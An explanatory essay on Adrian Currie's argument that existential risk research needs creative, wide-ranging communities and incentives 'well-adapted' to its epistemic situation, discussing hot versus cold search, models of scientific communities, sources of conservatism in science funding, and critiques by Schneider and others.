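# Adrian Currie on creativity and "well-adapted science" in existential risk research

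## What Currie means by a creative science

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019), Adrian Currie argues that today's scientific incentives favour cautious research on ideas that already look promising. He thinks the study of existential risk needs communities that explore much more widely. He concludes that incentives should fit the problem a field faces, and he calls a field "well-adapted" when they do.

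Currie is a philosopher of science who wrote the paper at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to an interview by CRASSH, a humanities institute at the same university, his work there concerned how the culture of science affects our ability to understand and prevent improbable events with very large effects. The paper appeared in *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science*, in a special issue that he edited, and appeared again in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. The special issue's six papers deal with what Currie calls "promotion questions" in his introduction, *Creativity, conservativeness & the social epistemology of science* (2018). These are questions about which features shape a scientific community and which of them someone could change to get better knowledge out of it.

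Questions like these belong to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how groups gain knowledge. It differs from an older tradition that asked what a single person should believe given the evidence of the senses. Social epistemologists argue that scientists depend on colleagues, journals, databases and funders at nearly every step, so a group of sensible individuals may still search badly, which is what worries Currie.

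Currie defines existential risk unusually broadly, as a threat to the existence of some thing. A pedestrian takes a personal existential risk by crossing the road, and humanity takes one by stockpiling nuclear weapons. He admits that this definition is idiosyncratic, but he wants to separate existential risks, which are always relative to whatever might cease to exist, from catastrophic ones, which people measure in deaths or money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Currie quotes for comparison, counts a risk as existential if it threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or would wreck that life's chances of a good future, even if people survived. In practice, Currie's paper is about human extinction and the loss of crucial parts of civilization, mostly through new technologies such as artificial intelligence and synthetic biology.

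### Hot and cold searches

Currie pictures the possible answers or approaches to a problem as places that researchers can visit, which together make up a *solution space*. Researchers start with *priors*, a term from Bayesian statistics for their estimates of how likely each approach is to work before they have tried it. Currie's illustration is the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Nearly everyone guesses that 9 comes next because they expect simple patterns, but the four numbers also fit other rules. The next number would be 11 if the sequence were the odd primes with 1 added, or 2 if it were the decimal digits of 359 divided by 2,645.

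In a *cold search*, the researcher follows such expectations. She starts with the approach she finds most plausible and tries everything similar before moving on. In a *hot search*, she gives her expectations less weight and jumps to approaches she considers unlikely to work, sometimes even ones that have failed before. The terms come from thermodynamics, since molecules move faster in a hot gas than in a cold one.

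Currie took the contrast from researchers who study children, and they had borrowed it from computer science. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, explains the dilemma with a choice of restaurants. An old favourite guarantees a good meal but teaches you nothing, while you will learn something from a new place, which may be worse or may be better than anything you know. Programmers face the same trade-off between exploration and exploitation when a program has to find the best solution in a space too large to check. A low-temperature search makes small changes and keeps those that help. This is quick, but it can leave the program on a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. A high-temperature search jumps around and wastes many trials, but it has a better chance of finding the better solution.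 Simulated annealing, one of the best compromises, starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it.

Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, proposed that childhood and adolescence are the hot phase of a human life. They tested the idea with a machine that lit up when the right blocks, called "blickets", were placed on it. In one condition, the training trials showed that the machine needed two blocks at once, a rule adults find strange. Participants then saw new blocks whose behaviour could be explained by either this rule or the more ordinary one that a single block is enough. Among four-year-olds, 92 per cent judged the key new block by the two-block rule, compared with 56 per cent at six to seven, 60 per cent at nine to eleven, 28 per cent at twelve to fourteen and 25 per cent among adults. But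 in a second experiment, about why people act as they do, twelve- to fourteen-year-olds were more willing than either six-year-olds or adults to accept an explanation that went against their initial bias.

The experiment supports less than Currie's use of it might suggest. The children had evidence for the odd rule in front of them, and they were better than adults at following that evidence to an unlikely conclusion. A scientist who jumps to an approach with no evidence in its favour is doing something different. The experiment also studied individuals, whereas Currie wants to describe communities, for which he needs a further definition.

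### One definition for a person, another for a community

Currie treats a researcher's creativity as proportional to how likely she is to attempt a distant solution, with distance judged relative to her own priors. He treats a community's creativity as proportional to how likely its members are to collectively explore a wide solution space.

Under the individual definition, a researcher who thinks all approaches equally likely cannot be creative, whichever she picks, because no approach is far from what she already believes. This is odd, since Gopnik and colleagues treat such a "flat" prior as one likely source of children's broad search. The community definition avoids the problem because it concerns only how wide a range of approaches the group covers, and it is the one that matters for Currie's argument.

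An invented example shows how far the two definitions can diverge. Five approaches to a problem, A to E, have priors of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and three researchers try one approach each. If all three share these priors and search cold, they all try A, and the group covers one approach. If they search cold but have different favourites, say A, B and C, the group covers three. If each picks at random, the chance that all three miss any given approach is 0.8³, or about 0.51, so the group covers 5 × (1 − 0.8³) = 2.44 approaches on average. Researchers who stick to different favourites therefore cover more approaches than researchers who pick at random do on average, so a community can be creative even if none of its members are.

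Suppose also that exactly one of the five approaches works and that one trial is enough to show it. The group's chance of finding it then depends on how good the priors are.

| The three researchers | Approaches covered | Chance of success if the priors are accurate | Chance of success if all five are really equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, all favouring A | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Cold, favouring A, B and C | 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
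| Choosing at random | 2.44 on average | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Choosing at random is the worst of the three policies when the priors are accurate, but it easily beats sending everyone to A when they are worthless. Cold searchers who disagree with each other do best in both columns, which is a reason to be careful about inferring that this field needs bolder people from the claim that it needs a creative community.

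Currie also points out that a community of hot-searching individuals may not be creative if information about earlier searches is lost. In the example, five random trials without a record cover about 3.4 of the five approaches on average, because people repeat one another's failures. With a shared record, five trials cover all five.

For Currie, a creative search need not be exhaustive. Given enough time, a cold community and a hot one may both try everything from A to E, but in a different order. The cold community works outwards from A, while the hot one tries D or E early and fills in the gaps later.

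Creativity does not always increase risk, either. Searching widely often costs more, but Currie notes that researchers who know almost nothing about the terrain may run no greater risk by doing so than by staying where they happen to be. The last column of the table shows this situation. Because knowledge of the terrain varies from field to field, he insists on describing each field's circumstances in detail before recommending anything.

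Currie's account also leaves out ingenuity. Some people have a trained sense of which outlandish ideas might work, and it is hard to distinguish their leaps from chaotic ones by distance alone. Currie concedes this, and also that a cold search can involve creativity. Most philosophers would consider the omission large. On the standard view, as Julia Sánchez-Dorado describes it in *Novel & worthy* (2020), a creative product must be valuable as well as new. Currie's definition does not require value, so a community that explores a wide range of bad ideas is creative in his sense. He uses "creative" to describe how spread out a community's ideas are, and much of his argument is more plausible if the word is replaced with "wide-ranging".

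### The dinosaur family tree

Currie's example of a science warming up comes from palaeontology. From the late 1880s onwards, researchers divided dinosaurs into the "bird-hipped" Ornithischia, such as *Triceratops*, and the "lizard-hipped" Saurischia, which included both the theropods (the group that contains *Tyrannosaurus* and birds) and the long-necked sauropods and their relatives. In *A novel hypothesis of dinosaur relationships and early dinosaur evolution* (2017), Baron, Norman and Barrett complained that earlier studies had included very few early ornithischians and had built in untested assumptions about how the groups were related. They scored 74 kinds of dinosaur and near-dinosaur for 457 anatomical characters, leaving those assumptions out. Their analysis grouped the theropods with the ornithischians, splitting the traditional Saurischia. Keeping Saurischia together would have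 added 20 evolutionary steps to the tree.

A critical reanalysis by Max Langer and colleagues recovered the traditional tree, but with such weak support that the new one could not be statistically ruled out. Currie draws no conclusion about which tree is right. He is interested in the fact that, after 2017, hypotheses about early dinosaurs no longer had to fit inside the old division. Later analyses bear him out on this, as they have grouped the three main lineages in every possible way. *A new herrerasaurian dinosaur from the Upper Triassic Upper Maleri Formation*, a more recent fossil study, found strong support for the traditional lizard-hipped group, in 100 per cent of resamplings of one dataset and 91 per cent of another on average. If that result holds, palaeontologists will have explored much of the solution space and returned to the traditional tree, which would still be a creative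 period by Currie's definition.

### Bandits and landscapes

Philosophers have studied communities like these with simple computer models, and Currie connects his definitions to two families of them. In a *bandit model*, named after the slot machine, simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two levers. Each lever succeeds with a fixed probability, which the scientists estimate from the results they see. A scientist who settles early is efficient but may keep choosing the worse lever. Kevin Zollman (2010) added a network that determines whose results each scientist can see. When everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck on the better lever can lead the whole group to abandon it. A few scientists are likely to keep trying it if they see only some of their colleagues' results, so the group explores more without anyone becoming more adventurous.

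In Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's (2009) version of an *epistemic landscape model*, each square on a grid is an approach to a topic, and its height represents the importance of what scientists can find there. "Followers" prefer squares that others have visited, and "mavericks" avoid them. If there are too many followers, they can get stuck together on a minor peak, but working independently takes mavericks more effort. In most of these models scientists move only to neighbouring squares, so even a maverick cannot make a hot jump to a distant square. A population that includes mavericks still explores more of the grid than one without them.

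The models support the conclusion of the A-to-E arithmetic that the spread of a community depends on who sees what and who follows whom, as well as on temperament. They also share a limitation with that example, which is that the modeller lays out every lever and every square before the scientists start.

### Approaches that nobody has thought of

Mike Schneider's objection begins here. In *Creativity in the social epistemology of science* (2020; published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2021), he uses remarks that the physicist Carlo Rovelli made about guesswork in his own field to argue against Currie.

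Rovelli (2018), in *Physics Needs Philosophy. Philosophy Needs Physics*, attacks the "why not?" ideology, the belief that any new idea deserves study so long as nobody has refuted it. He blames it on a careless reading of Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn, and thinks it has produced a great deal of useless theory. He says arbitrary jumps have never been an effective way to do science, because there are too many possibilities for anyone to hit a good one by luck. More importantly, people are less imaginative than they suppose, and when they believe they are speculating widely they mostly produce "rearrangements of old tunes". In his account, the radical ideas that worked were forced on scientists by data or by problems in existing theories. Kepler was using ellipses only as an approximation for the orbit of Mars and was astonished to find that they fitted better than his own model. Copernicus and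 Einstein had little new data, but they had studied very successful theories closely enough to see what was wrong with them.

Hot search covers only ideas that someone has already conceived. In the invented example, if the right approach is F, which nobody has thought of, the researchers won't find it however much they jump among A, B, C, D and E. Their five priors add up to 1, which leaves no probability for F. They could reserve some for "something else", but that isn't an approach anyone can try. Worse, a community can rarely tell whether the right answer is missing from the ideas it is considering or is among them but unpopular.

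Not all of Rovelli's evidence supports Schneider's argument. One of his examples is supersymmetry, a theory whose predicted particles a generation of physicists expected to see at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, but which did not appear. By Currie's definition, a large community gathered around one speculative idea is short on creativity. The rivals to general relativity are a better case for Rovelli. Theorists had spent decades working on a great many of them when, in 2017, signals from two merging neutron stars ruled out many at once. That wide search produced nothing better than the theory physicists already had. Even so, one could see this as a normal part of exploring, and Rovelli does not estimate what a narrower search would have missed.

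Currie's own example supports the objection. Several anatomists had already noted similarities between theropods and ornithischians, and Baron and colleagues based their new tree on the largest dataset of early dinosaurs yet assembled, so they were not leaping to a hypothesis they thought improbable. This is close to Rovelli's view that novelty arises under pressure from data. The range of respectable hypotheses certainly widened afterwards, but not because of a hot search.

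Currie anticipates part of this difficulty. He grants that his account leaves out ingenuity, and suggests that one might repair it by looking at how researchers update their priors. That would help explain why some jumps are better than others, but not how F gets onto the map. *The Role of Imagination in Making Water from Moon Rocks*, by Michael Stuart and Hannah Sargeant, looks at that step more directly. It describes space scientists who deliberately drop assumptions about what is realistic, starting with those they hold least confidently and moving to firmer ones until they find a plausible solution. This procedure is orderly, and would probably count as fairly cold on Currie's scale.

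The objection does not refute Currie's more modest claim that spreading people out will help a field that neglects existing approaches because everyone prefers the same one. But Currie cannot assume that a community creative in his sense will also be good at having new ideas. Schneider concludes that nobody yet understands well how creativity and conservatism affect the health of a science. Currie's account may still suit existential risk better than it suits physics. The scientists Rovelli admires could start from a theory that worked or from many precise observations. People who study unprecedented threats usually have neither, so the advice to wait for data or contradictions to force a new idea is of little use to them. Whether hot search is more useful depends on how many of the approaches they need have already been thought of.

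## Why scientific incentives favour cautious research

Currie's case also needs the claim that, as science is now organized, scientists who want jobs, grants and status usually do best by searching cold. He calls his argument for this claim "informal" and takes the historical part of it from the philosopher Kyle Stanford.

In earlier work, Stanford argued that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that their own evidence supported reasonably well, and that today's scientists probably do the same. Critics replied that modern scientific communities should miss fewer alternatives because they are larger and better connected. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) responds that modern communities miss more alternatives than earlier ones did, because of three changes in how scientists work.

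Until the middle of the nineteenth century, few people earned a living from research. Charles Darwin was a gentleman amateur and Gregor Mendel was a monk. Wealthy patrons supported some scientists but rarely knew enough to dictate a theory or a method, and different patrons wanted different things. Once research became a profession, scientists depended on the good opinion of colleagues with similar training, and they could lose a post over an idea those colleagues found silly.

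After the Second World War, governments began to pay for academic research through competitive grants for particular projects. Earlier professional scientists had to impress their colleagues with results, but they could reach those results however they liked. Grant applicants have to persuade a panel before they begin. Panels may reject unorthodox proposals, and applicants who expect this stop submitting them. In a survey published in 1989, two-thirds of applicants to the US National Science Foundation agreed that the agency was unlikely to fund high-risk exploratory research.

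The growth of "big science", with its large laboratories and shared facilities, put more young scientists to work on someone else's research programme. A laboratory head who takes a chance on a strange idea also risks the jobs of everyone who works there. Stanford cites figures from the US National Institutes of Health, where the median age at which researchers with a PhD won their first major grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Investigators under 40 received over half of the competitive awards in 1980 but fewer than 17 per cent in 2003.

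These figures show that scientists become independent later, but that makes science more cautious only if young scientists have bolder ideas, as Thomas Kuhn believed. Stanford does not measure whether the range of theories has shrunk, and he admits that his three changes are hard to weigh against the growth and increasing diversity of scientific communities. Currie's argument requires only that today's incentives favour caution, so it does not depend on the comparison with Darwin's day.

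### Ten sources of caution

Currie expands Stanford's account into a list of ten sources of conservatism. They fall into four groups.

| Mechanism | Sources on Currie's list | How they might encourage caution |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Peer review; informal gatekeeping; the public eye | Scientists succeed by pleasing their peers and lose their good name by backing odd ideas; the public may overreact or lose faith |
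| How funders give money | Centralized funding; explicit success criteria | A few large funders lean towards big, safe projects; applicants struggle to sell research whose results they cannot predict |
| What journals publish | A single standard for publication | Scientists choose questions likely to give the kind of result that journals accept |
| How careers and training work | Disciplinary focus; a crowded job market; shared teaching; differences in how well laboratories pass on their success | Work between disciplines harms careers; job-seekers look for safe bets; students absorb a consensus; cautious methods are easier to hand down |

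The shortage of permanent academic jobs gives PhD students good reason to avoid projects that may produce nothing for five years. Currie cites a 2017 editorial in *Nature* about a survey of more than 5,000 early-career scientists, three-quarters of whom intended to stay in science. In the United Kingdom, only three or four in every hundred PhD students will get a permanent university post.

Other entries on Currie's list are weaker. Public overreaction and loss of trust are real dangers for a field that studies human extinction, but Currie does not explain why they would make its researchers explore fewer ideas. He also complains that peer review is slow, but this delays orthodox and unorthodox work alike.

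Currie calls the list "speculative" and expects some of it to be wrong. He does not estimate how much each source matters, and he concedes that some incentives, perhaps including prizes such as the Nobel, reward risk. He also sets aside the question of which sources are accidents of today's institutions and which would arise in any research community. Bedessem (2019), in *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research*, addresses part of this question by looking for sources of conservatism inherent in research itself. If there are many, better incentives will achieve less than Currie hopes.

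### Reputation traps

Currie's example of informal gatekeeping is the "reputation trap", an idea he takes from Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) uses the term for a subject with such a bad name that anyone who approaches it with an open mind gets a bad name too. Outsiders stay away to protect their reputations, and respectable scientists ignore any evidence from people already working on the subject because of who is offering it. The subject could therefore stay disreputable even if its claims were true.

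Price's example is cold fusion, the idea that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can also happen near room temperature. Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed evidence for it in 1989, but other scientists failed to reproduce their results. Price argues that such a failure justifies only a provisional verdict. Yet when researchers later reported successful replications, most scientists dismissed the reports because they already "knew" that cold fusion was pseudoscience. He thinks this habit is dangerous when wrongly ignoring an idea would do far more harm than wrongly pursuing it, as with a warning about a catastrophic new technology. In 2012 he told the astronomer Martin Rees that some of the topics they wanted their new centre to study seemed "a bit flakey". They hoped that Cambridge's reputation would help make these topics respectable.

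The example also shows why scientists avoid some subjects. In 2015 Price was impressed by Andrea Rossi, an engineer who said he had a working cold fusion reactor, and he expected the field to become mainstream soon. Rossi's backers later refused to pay him, and by the end of 2017 neither the evidence from the resulting lawsuit nor a demonstration in Stockholm had given Price much confidence in the device. Price accepts that reputation traps usually serve ordinary science well. But it is hard to know in advance which subjects deserve their bad reputation, and he is not sure how to escape the harmful traps without letting in too much nonsense.

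### Competition between laboratories

Stanford suggests that fierce competition for jobs discourages risk. O'Connor (2019) tested a version of this idea with a simulation in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, published in the same special issue as Currie's paper. In the simulation, successful laboratories train more of the next generation's laboratory heads, who use the research strategy they were taught rather than choosing one. One style of research can therefore spread by a process like natural selection.

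The simulation starts with 100 laboratories, each equally likely to be cautious or risk-taking. In every round, a cautious laboratory has an 80 per cent chance of completing a project worth 1 unit of credit. A risky success earns between 2 and 20 units, depending on the setting. Each risk-taking laboratory has its own, lower chance of success, and many have no chance at all. The oldest laboratory in a random sample then closes, and the one with the most credit in another sample founds a new laboratory of the same type. O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each setting.

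The cautious laboratories did not always take over when they earned more on average. In one setting, risky and cautious science won equally often when a risky success earned 10 units, even though risk-takers averaged only about 0.5 units a round, against 0.8 for the cautious. This happened because risk-takers vary so much. By O'Connor's formula, the best of them in this setting have an 18 per cent chance of success, which is worth 1.8 units a round. They therefore tend to have the most credit, and the laboratories with the most credit start new ones. When O'Connor strengthened the competition by drawing larger samples, risk-taking won more often, contrary to Stanford's suggestion.

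Cautious laboratories have an advantage in that their success is easier to teach. An economist who models household bargaining can train students to build similar models, but Einstein's students could not count on producing another theory of relativity. O'Connor varied how often the students of risk-takers inherited their supervisor's chance of success. When they rarely did, cautious science tended to win, though a large enough reward could overcome this. In one setting where students inherited none of their supervisor's advantage, a reward of 10 units produced a tie, and at nearly 16 units the risk-takers won every time.

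Individual choice can therefore favour caution even when selection among laboratories favours risk. A scientist who cares only about credit should choose an expected 0.8 units over 0.5, even while risk-taking laboratories are spreading around her. Currie agrees that O'Connor's result should make people hesitate before assuming that competition selects for caution, and he includes her point about inheritance in his list. He also keeps the crowded job market there, which is consistent if crowding frightens individuals into caution. But neither Currie nor O'Connor shows which effect is larger in real science. O'Connor adds that her simulation leaves out the short time young researchers have to publish before they need a job, a pressure that may favour dependable projects.

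### When a failed gamble looks like idleness

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, explain scientists' caution without assuming prejudice against strange ideas. They treat the scientific community as an employer that cannot watch its staff. Each scientist decides how hard to work and how risky a project to try. She would rather avoid effort, but she does not mind risk in itself. A riskier project is more likely to leave her with nothing to publish, but its result is more valuable on average if it succeeds. Other scientists, whose opinion decides her career, see her publications but not how hard she worked or which risky projects she abandoned.

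If the scientific community could see how hard scientists worked, it could give everyone who worked hard the same reward, whatever they found. Scientists would then lose nothing by taking risks, and could take as much risk as was best for science. When effort is hidden, equal rewards give scientists no reason to work, so the community has to reward people who publish more than people who don't. This penalises scientists whose risky projects fail as well as those who don't work, because neither group has results to publish.

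The scientific community could make risky research attractive again by rewarding great discoveries very richly. But scientists' livelihoods would then depend heavily on luck, which they dislike. Since they largely set their own rules, they settle for more even rewards and safer projects.

Gross and Bergstrom give a numerical example in which effort *e* and risk *r* both run from 0 to 1. The chance of a publishable result is *e*(1 − *r*), and a published result has an average value of *r*, so a scientist's expected output is *er*(1 − *r*). This is highest, at 0.25, when she works as hard as possible on a project with a risk of one half. Under the rewards that scientists would choose for themselves, output is about 0.203, nearly a fifth lower. A planner who cared most about output could raise it to 0.25, but the scientists would be worse off.

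Gross and Bergstrom's model adds a cause of caution that Currie's list lacks. Even if every reviewer were open-minded and every journal published failures, scientists would still need a way to tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because too little effort went into it. The model does not fit very large projects, such as those in particle physics, because effort is visible in a big team. This source of caution should therefore be weak in some of the science that most worries Stanford. Gross and Bergstrom also prove their result only for the case in which effort affects only the chance of publication, although a second numerical example without that restriction gave the same result. They also assume that scientists are all alike and attempt one project each, whereas real scientists can balance a risky project with safer work.

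In *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, Heesen (2019) models a scientist who trades off a project's impact, its chance of success and the speed at which she can finish it. She earns credit at a rate equal to the three multiplied together. The best compromise varies between scientists because it depends on their skills, so someone suited to ambitious work earns the most credit as a maverick. Credit therefore does not push everybody towards caution, but nothing guarantees that a community will contain a useful number of mavericks.

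Raising the reward for high-impact work makes everyone more ambitious. In Heesen's example, one scientist's best level of impact rises from 0.38 to 0.53 and another's from 0.52 to 0.64. Two scientists with the same skills will still make the same choice, so a planner cannot use these rewards to turn only some of them into mavericks. The philosopher Michael Strevens has argued that credit proportional to impact spreads scientists efficiently across different problems. Extra rewards for bold work would depart from that rule, so they may spread scientists less efficiently. This is a problem for Currie, who wants a community that spreads out.

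### What researchers have measured

Scientists' caution is hard to measure because their failed projects mostly go unpublished. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) used about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts to map which chemicals scientists had studied together. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 per cent of the links repeated known ones, 12.4 per cent joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 per cent involved a new chemical.

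Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. For a scientist who cares only about citations, trying for a new link is worthwhile if it is at least 76 per cent as likely to succeed as repeating an old one, and trying for a new chemical is worthwhile if it is at least 65 per cent as likely. Foster and colleagues think the real chances are lower, which would make caution the better choice, but they could not check this without data on failures. Authors who had won major prizes published new links and chemicals more often than others, so the hope of a prize may explain why some scientists take the risk.

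The share of new links hardly changed over those 25 years, though one would expect it to fall if science were becoming steadily more cautious. Foster and colleagues still see a narrowing, because the number of untried links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. How much this matters depends on how many of the untried links were worth trying.

More recent evidence about funding is mixed. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) review several studies in *The geography of novel and atypical research*. Applicants to the European Research Council with a record of risky research were less likely to win grants, and reviewers for a Swiss programme gave lower ratings to scientists whose work was more novel. But early-career scientists who won European grants then did riskier research than those who were turned down. In Japan, competitive grants produced more novel work on average than block funding,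 though only for high-status scientists. Funders may choose cautiously and still give the winners room to take risks, so Stanford's complaint about competitive grants looks too sweeping.

Ke and colleagues also measured novelty themselves, by looking for unusual combinations of journals in the reference lists of almost 38 million papers. They found lasting differences between countries. The United States produced more than its share of atypical papers in every discipline, while China did so only in materials science, chemistry and computer science. National policy could partly explain these differences, but the study does not separate the effect of incentives from other differences between countries.

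Research on AI tools gives a more direct example of personal rewards conflicting with collective breadth. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Yet samples of AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than samples of other papers, and papers that cited the same AI-assisted work engaged with one another 22 per cent less. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing largely to AI users gathering in areas with plenty of data.

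The 4.63 per cent figure measures how AI-assisted papers differ from other research. Science as a whole has not shrunk by that much, because AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total. Hao and colleagues could not fully establish that AI caused the differences, and they regard their results on generative AI as preliminary.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to point the other way. It reports that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, although much depends on how scientists use it. This finding and the earlier one could both be true, because each paper might combine ideas in an unusual way while the papers as a group crowd around the same data-rich topics. Individual scientists would then look adventurous while their community explored less, the reverse of the cold searchers with different favourites in the A-to-E example.

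## Why existential risk calls for creative research, and what "well-adapted" means

Currie allows that cautious, cold search may be the best strategy in most fields. Whether a field needs a different strategy depends on its *epistemic situation*, meaning the obstacles to knowledge in that field and the resources researchers have for overcoming them. For example, fruit fly biologists can repeat very detailed experiments, but drug researchers cannot ethically do the same to people, so they rely on randomized trials. Currie finds four obstacles in typical existential risks, especially those from new technologies.

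### Four obstacles

Researchers usually build a theory of a kind of event by comparing many examples of it. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions leave traces in the rocks, so geologists can work out how often they happened and how they affected the climate. Our species has also survived natural hazards for about a hundred thousand years, which is some reason to expect we will survive them for another hundred years. We have no such record with new technologies. A science of existential risk therefore needs methods that work with very little evidence.

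Existential risks also tend to involve what Currie and Kirsten Walsh call "wild" systems. The parts of a wild system affect one another so much that researchers cannot study them separately, and shocks from outside make its behaviour irregular. Currie's example is an extreme solar flare, which he says would kill the roughly half a million people in the air at any one time, knock out all satellites and temporarily remove the ozone layer. The later effects are much harder to predict, because trade, transport, health care and politics would all be failing at once and making one another worse. Researchers need ways to study such chains of failure, since one might destroy a civilization even if no single shock could.

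The obstacle most relevant to creativity is what Currie calls second-order uncertainty. Researchers do not know how likely a given threat is, and they also do not know whether their list of threats is complete or which questions about those threats are worth asking. In the landscape models, they know neither the heights on the map nor where its edges are. Currie concludes that the field should explore, ideally with some systematic way of finding new sources of risk.

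Finally, human extinction attracts public attention. A young science will get many things wrong, and because the events are improbable, it will often be hard to tell when it is right. Governments may act rashly on a false alarm, or people may stop listening after several. Currie adds what the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people neglect a danger because it is rare. They find it hard to imagine what they have never seen, and their concern may even shrink as the number of possible victims grows. The threat of legal penalties is also weaker if the courts would collapse in the same catastrophe. The field therefore has to communicate carefully with the public and with governments.

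### From palaeontology to existential risk

Other sciences face these obstacles too, so Currie looks at how they cope. In 1985 the biologist Michael Soulé called conservation biology a *crisis discipline* and compared it to cancer research. A shared goal unites such a field, so conservation biology includes vets and land management experts as well as ecologists. Its members often have to give advice before they are comfortable with the evidence. Currie thinks existential risk research has the same character.

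He takes his other model from palaeontology, where evidence is also scarce. He calls palaeontologists "methodological omnivores" because they build tools for the case in front of them and use any method that might help. They also tell speculative stories about how past events were connected. These stories let evidence about one event bear on another, and they often suggest testable hypotheses.

Step by step, the argument is:

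1. Typical existential risks are unprecedented, involve wild systems, may include threats that nobody has thought of, and attract public attention.
2. Sciences that face similar obstacles succeed by combining disciplines, using many methods and speculating freely.
3. A science of existential risk should therefore work in the same way.
4. A community that works in this way explores a wide solution space, which makes it creative in Currie's sense.
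5. Therefore, a science of existential risk should be creative.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because researchers can use many methods without trying improbable solutions. Palaeontologists might study a dinosaur's growth by counting rings in its bones, analysing their chemistry and comparing them with crocodile bones, all to test one conventional hypothesis. Currie could reply that his definition, as he says, can also cover the range of evidence a community gathers. But his further claim that existential risk demands hot searches does not follow. A virologist, an economist and an engineer who each apply the standard methods of their own discipline are like the cold searchers who spread out because they favoured A, B and C. The argument therefore supports recruiting from many disciplines more than it supports encouraging researchers to try improbable solutions.

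The comparison with palaeontology is also imperfect, because a new fossil may refute a speculative story about dinosaurs, but researchers can rarely check their stories about unprecedented catastrophes against events. They can test parts of a scenario, such as how electrical equipment responds to a solar storm. Where testing is impossible, a wide search may leave them with many ideas and no good way to choose between them.

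The four obstacles do not all favour creativity. Second-order uncertainty is the best reason for it, because researchers whose priors are nearly worthless lose little by trying a wide range of ideas. Schneider's objection still applies, though, because a hot search cannot reach threats that nobody has conceived. Wild systems may call for patient modelling of how familiar parts interact, which could be quite cold work. Public attention may be a reason for caution, because a field that tries many unlikely ideas will make more visible mistakes and may lose trust. The field could explore widely and still be careful about what it announces, but Currie does not discuss how.

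Currie acknowledges that not all existential risks share the four features. Asteroid impacts have precedents, and astronomers know what to look for, so a methodical survey of the sky may be the right approach. His conclusion applies best to new technologies, though even there it needs to be checked for each risk.

### Incentives that fit the problem

Currie calls a scientific community *well-adapted* to the extent that its incentives promote the research outcomes people want, given its epistemic situation. This is different from scientists being adapted to their incentives. A young researcher who avoids strange projects because they would lose her a job has adapted very well to her incentives, but her community may still be badly adapted if it needs those projects.

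Currie also contrasts his idea with the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *well-ordered science*. In Kitcher's ideal, people decide which research to pursue by weighing their informed preferences against how efficiently each programme would satisfy them, its financial cost and its ethical drawbacks. Currie replies that a programme's efficiency, cost and ethical drawbacks depend partly on how scientists are organized, which people can change.

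Suppose that an informed panel decides, after weighing all this, to fund research on how a country would feed itself if trade collapsed. The panel offers two-year grants and renews them according to how many papers each scientist publishes in the leading journals of her own discipline. Crop scientists refine their crop models, economists refine their trade models, and nobody works out how a fuel shortage would affect the harvest. The choice of question is well-ordered, but the research is not well-adapted. A defender of Kitcher could say that a panel weighing all the drawbacks would consider the effects of its grant rules, so the two ideas may differ more in emphasis than in principle.

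The definition does not favour creativity in itself. If a field has reliable theories and a clear list of things left to measure, cautious incentives are well-adapted to it, and a fund for wild ideas would waste money. The definition also does not specify which outcomes people should want, so Currie still needs something like Kitcher's account for that. It is hardest to apply to the problems Currie most wants to use it for, because people who do not yet understand a problem well will also struggle to say which incentives suit it.

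### Awarding grants by lottery

Shahar Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* gives an example of how the best incentives can depend on the problem. Avin, who was Currie's colleague in Cambridge, added a funding agency to the landscape model. Scientists in his simulation hold grants for two to seven years. When a grant ends, the scientist adds her project's value to the field's total and applies to work on the best neighbouring square. She competes with newcomers who start at random places, and about one application in five succeeds.

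The landscape changes over the 50 simulated years. A finished project loses its value, because nobody needs to make the same discovery twice. A major discovery also makes similar projects less valuable and creates a new hill at a random spot. Avin compared five ways of choosing whom to fund.

| Rule | Who gets the grants |
|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | Applicants with the most valuable projects, wherever they are; no real funder could do this |
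| Peer review | The best applicants whose projects are close enough to past or present work for reviewers to judge |
| Lottery | Applicants drawn at random |
| "Old boys" | The original scientists, with no newcomers |
| Triage | Half chosen by peer review, half drawn at random from projects that reviewers cannot judge |

*Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, an earlier version of the study, reports results for landscapes of two sizes. On a grid of 50 × 50 squares, the lottery, peer review and "old boys" perform about equally well, though the lottery is at a slight disadvantage because it doesn't use information from past successes. On a grid of 500 × 500, the lottery does far better than the other two. New hills on a large grid usually appear where reviewers cannot see them, but a lottery can still fund someone who happens to start there.

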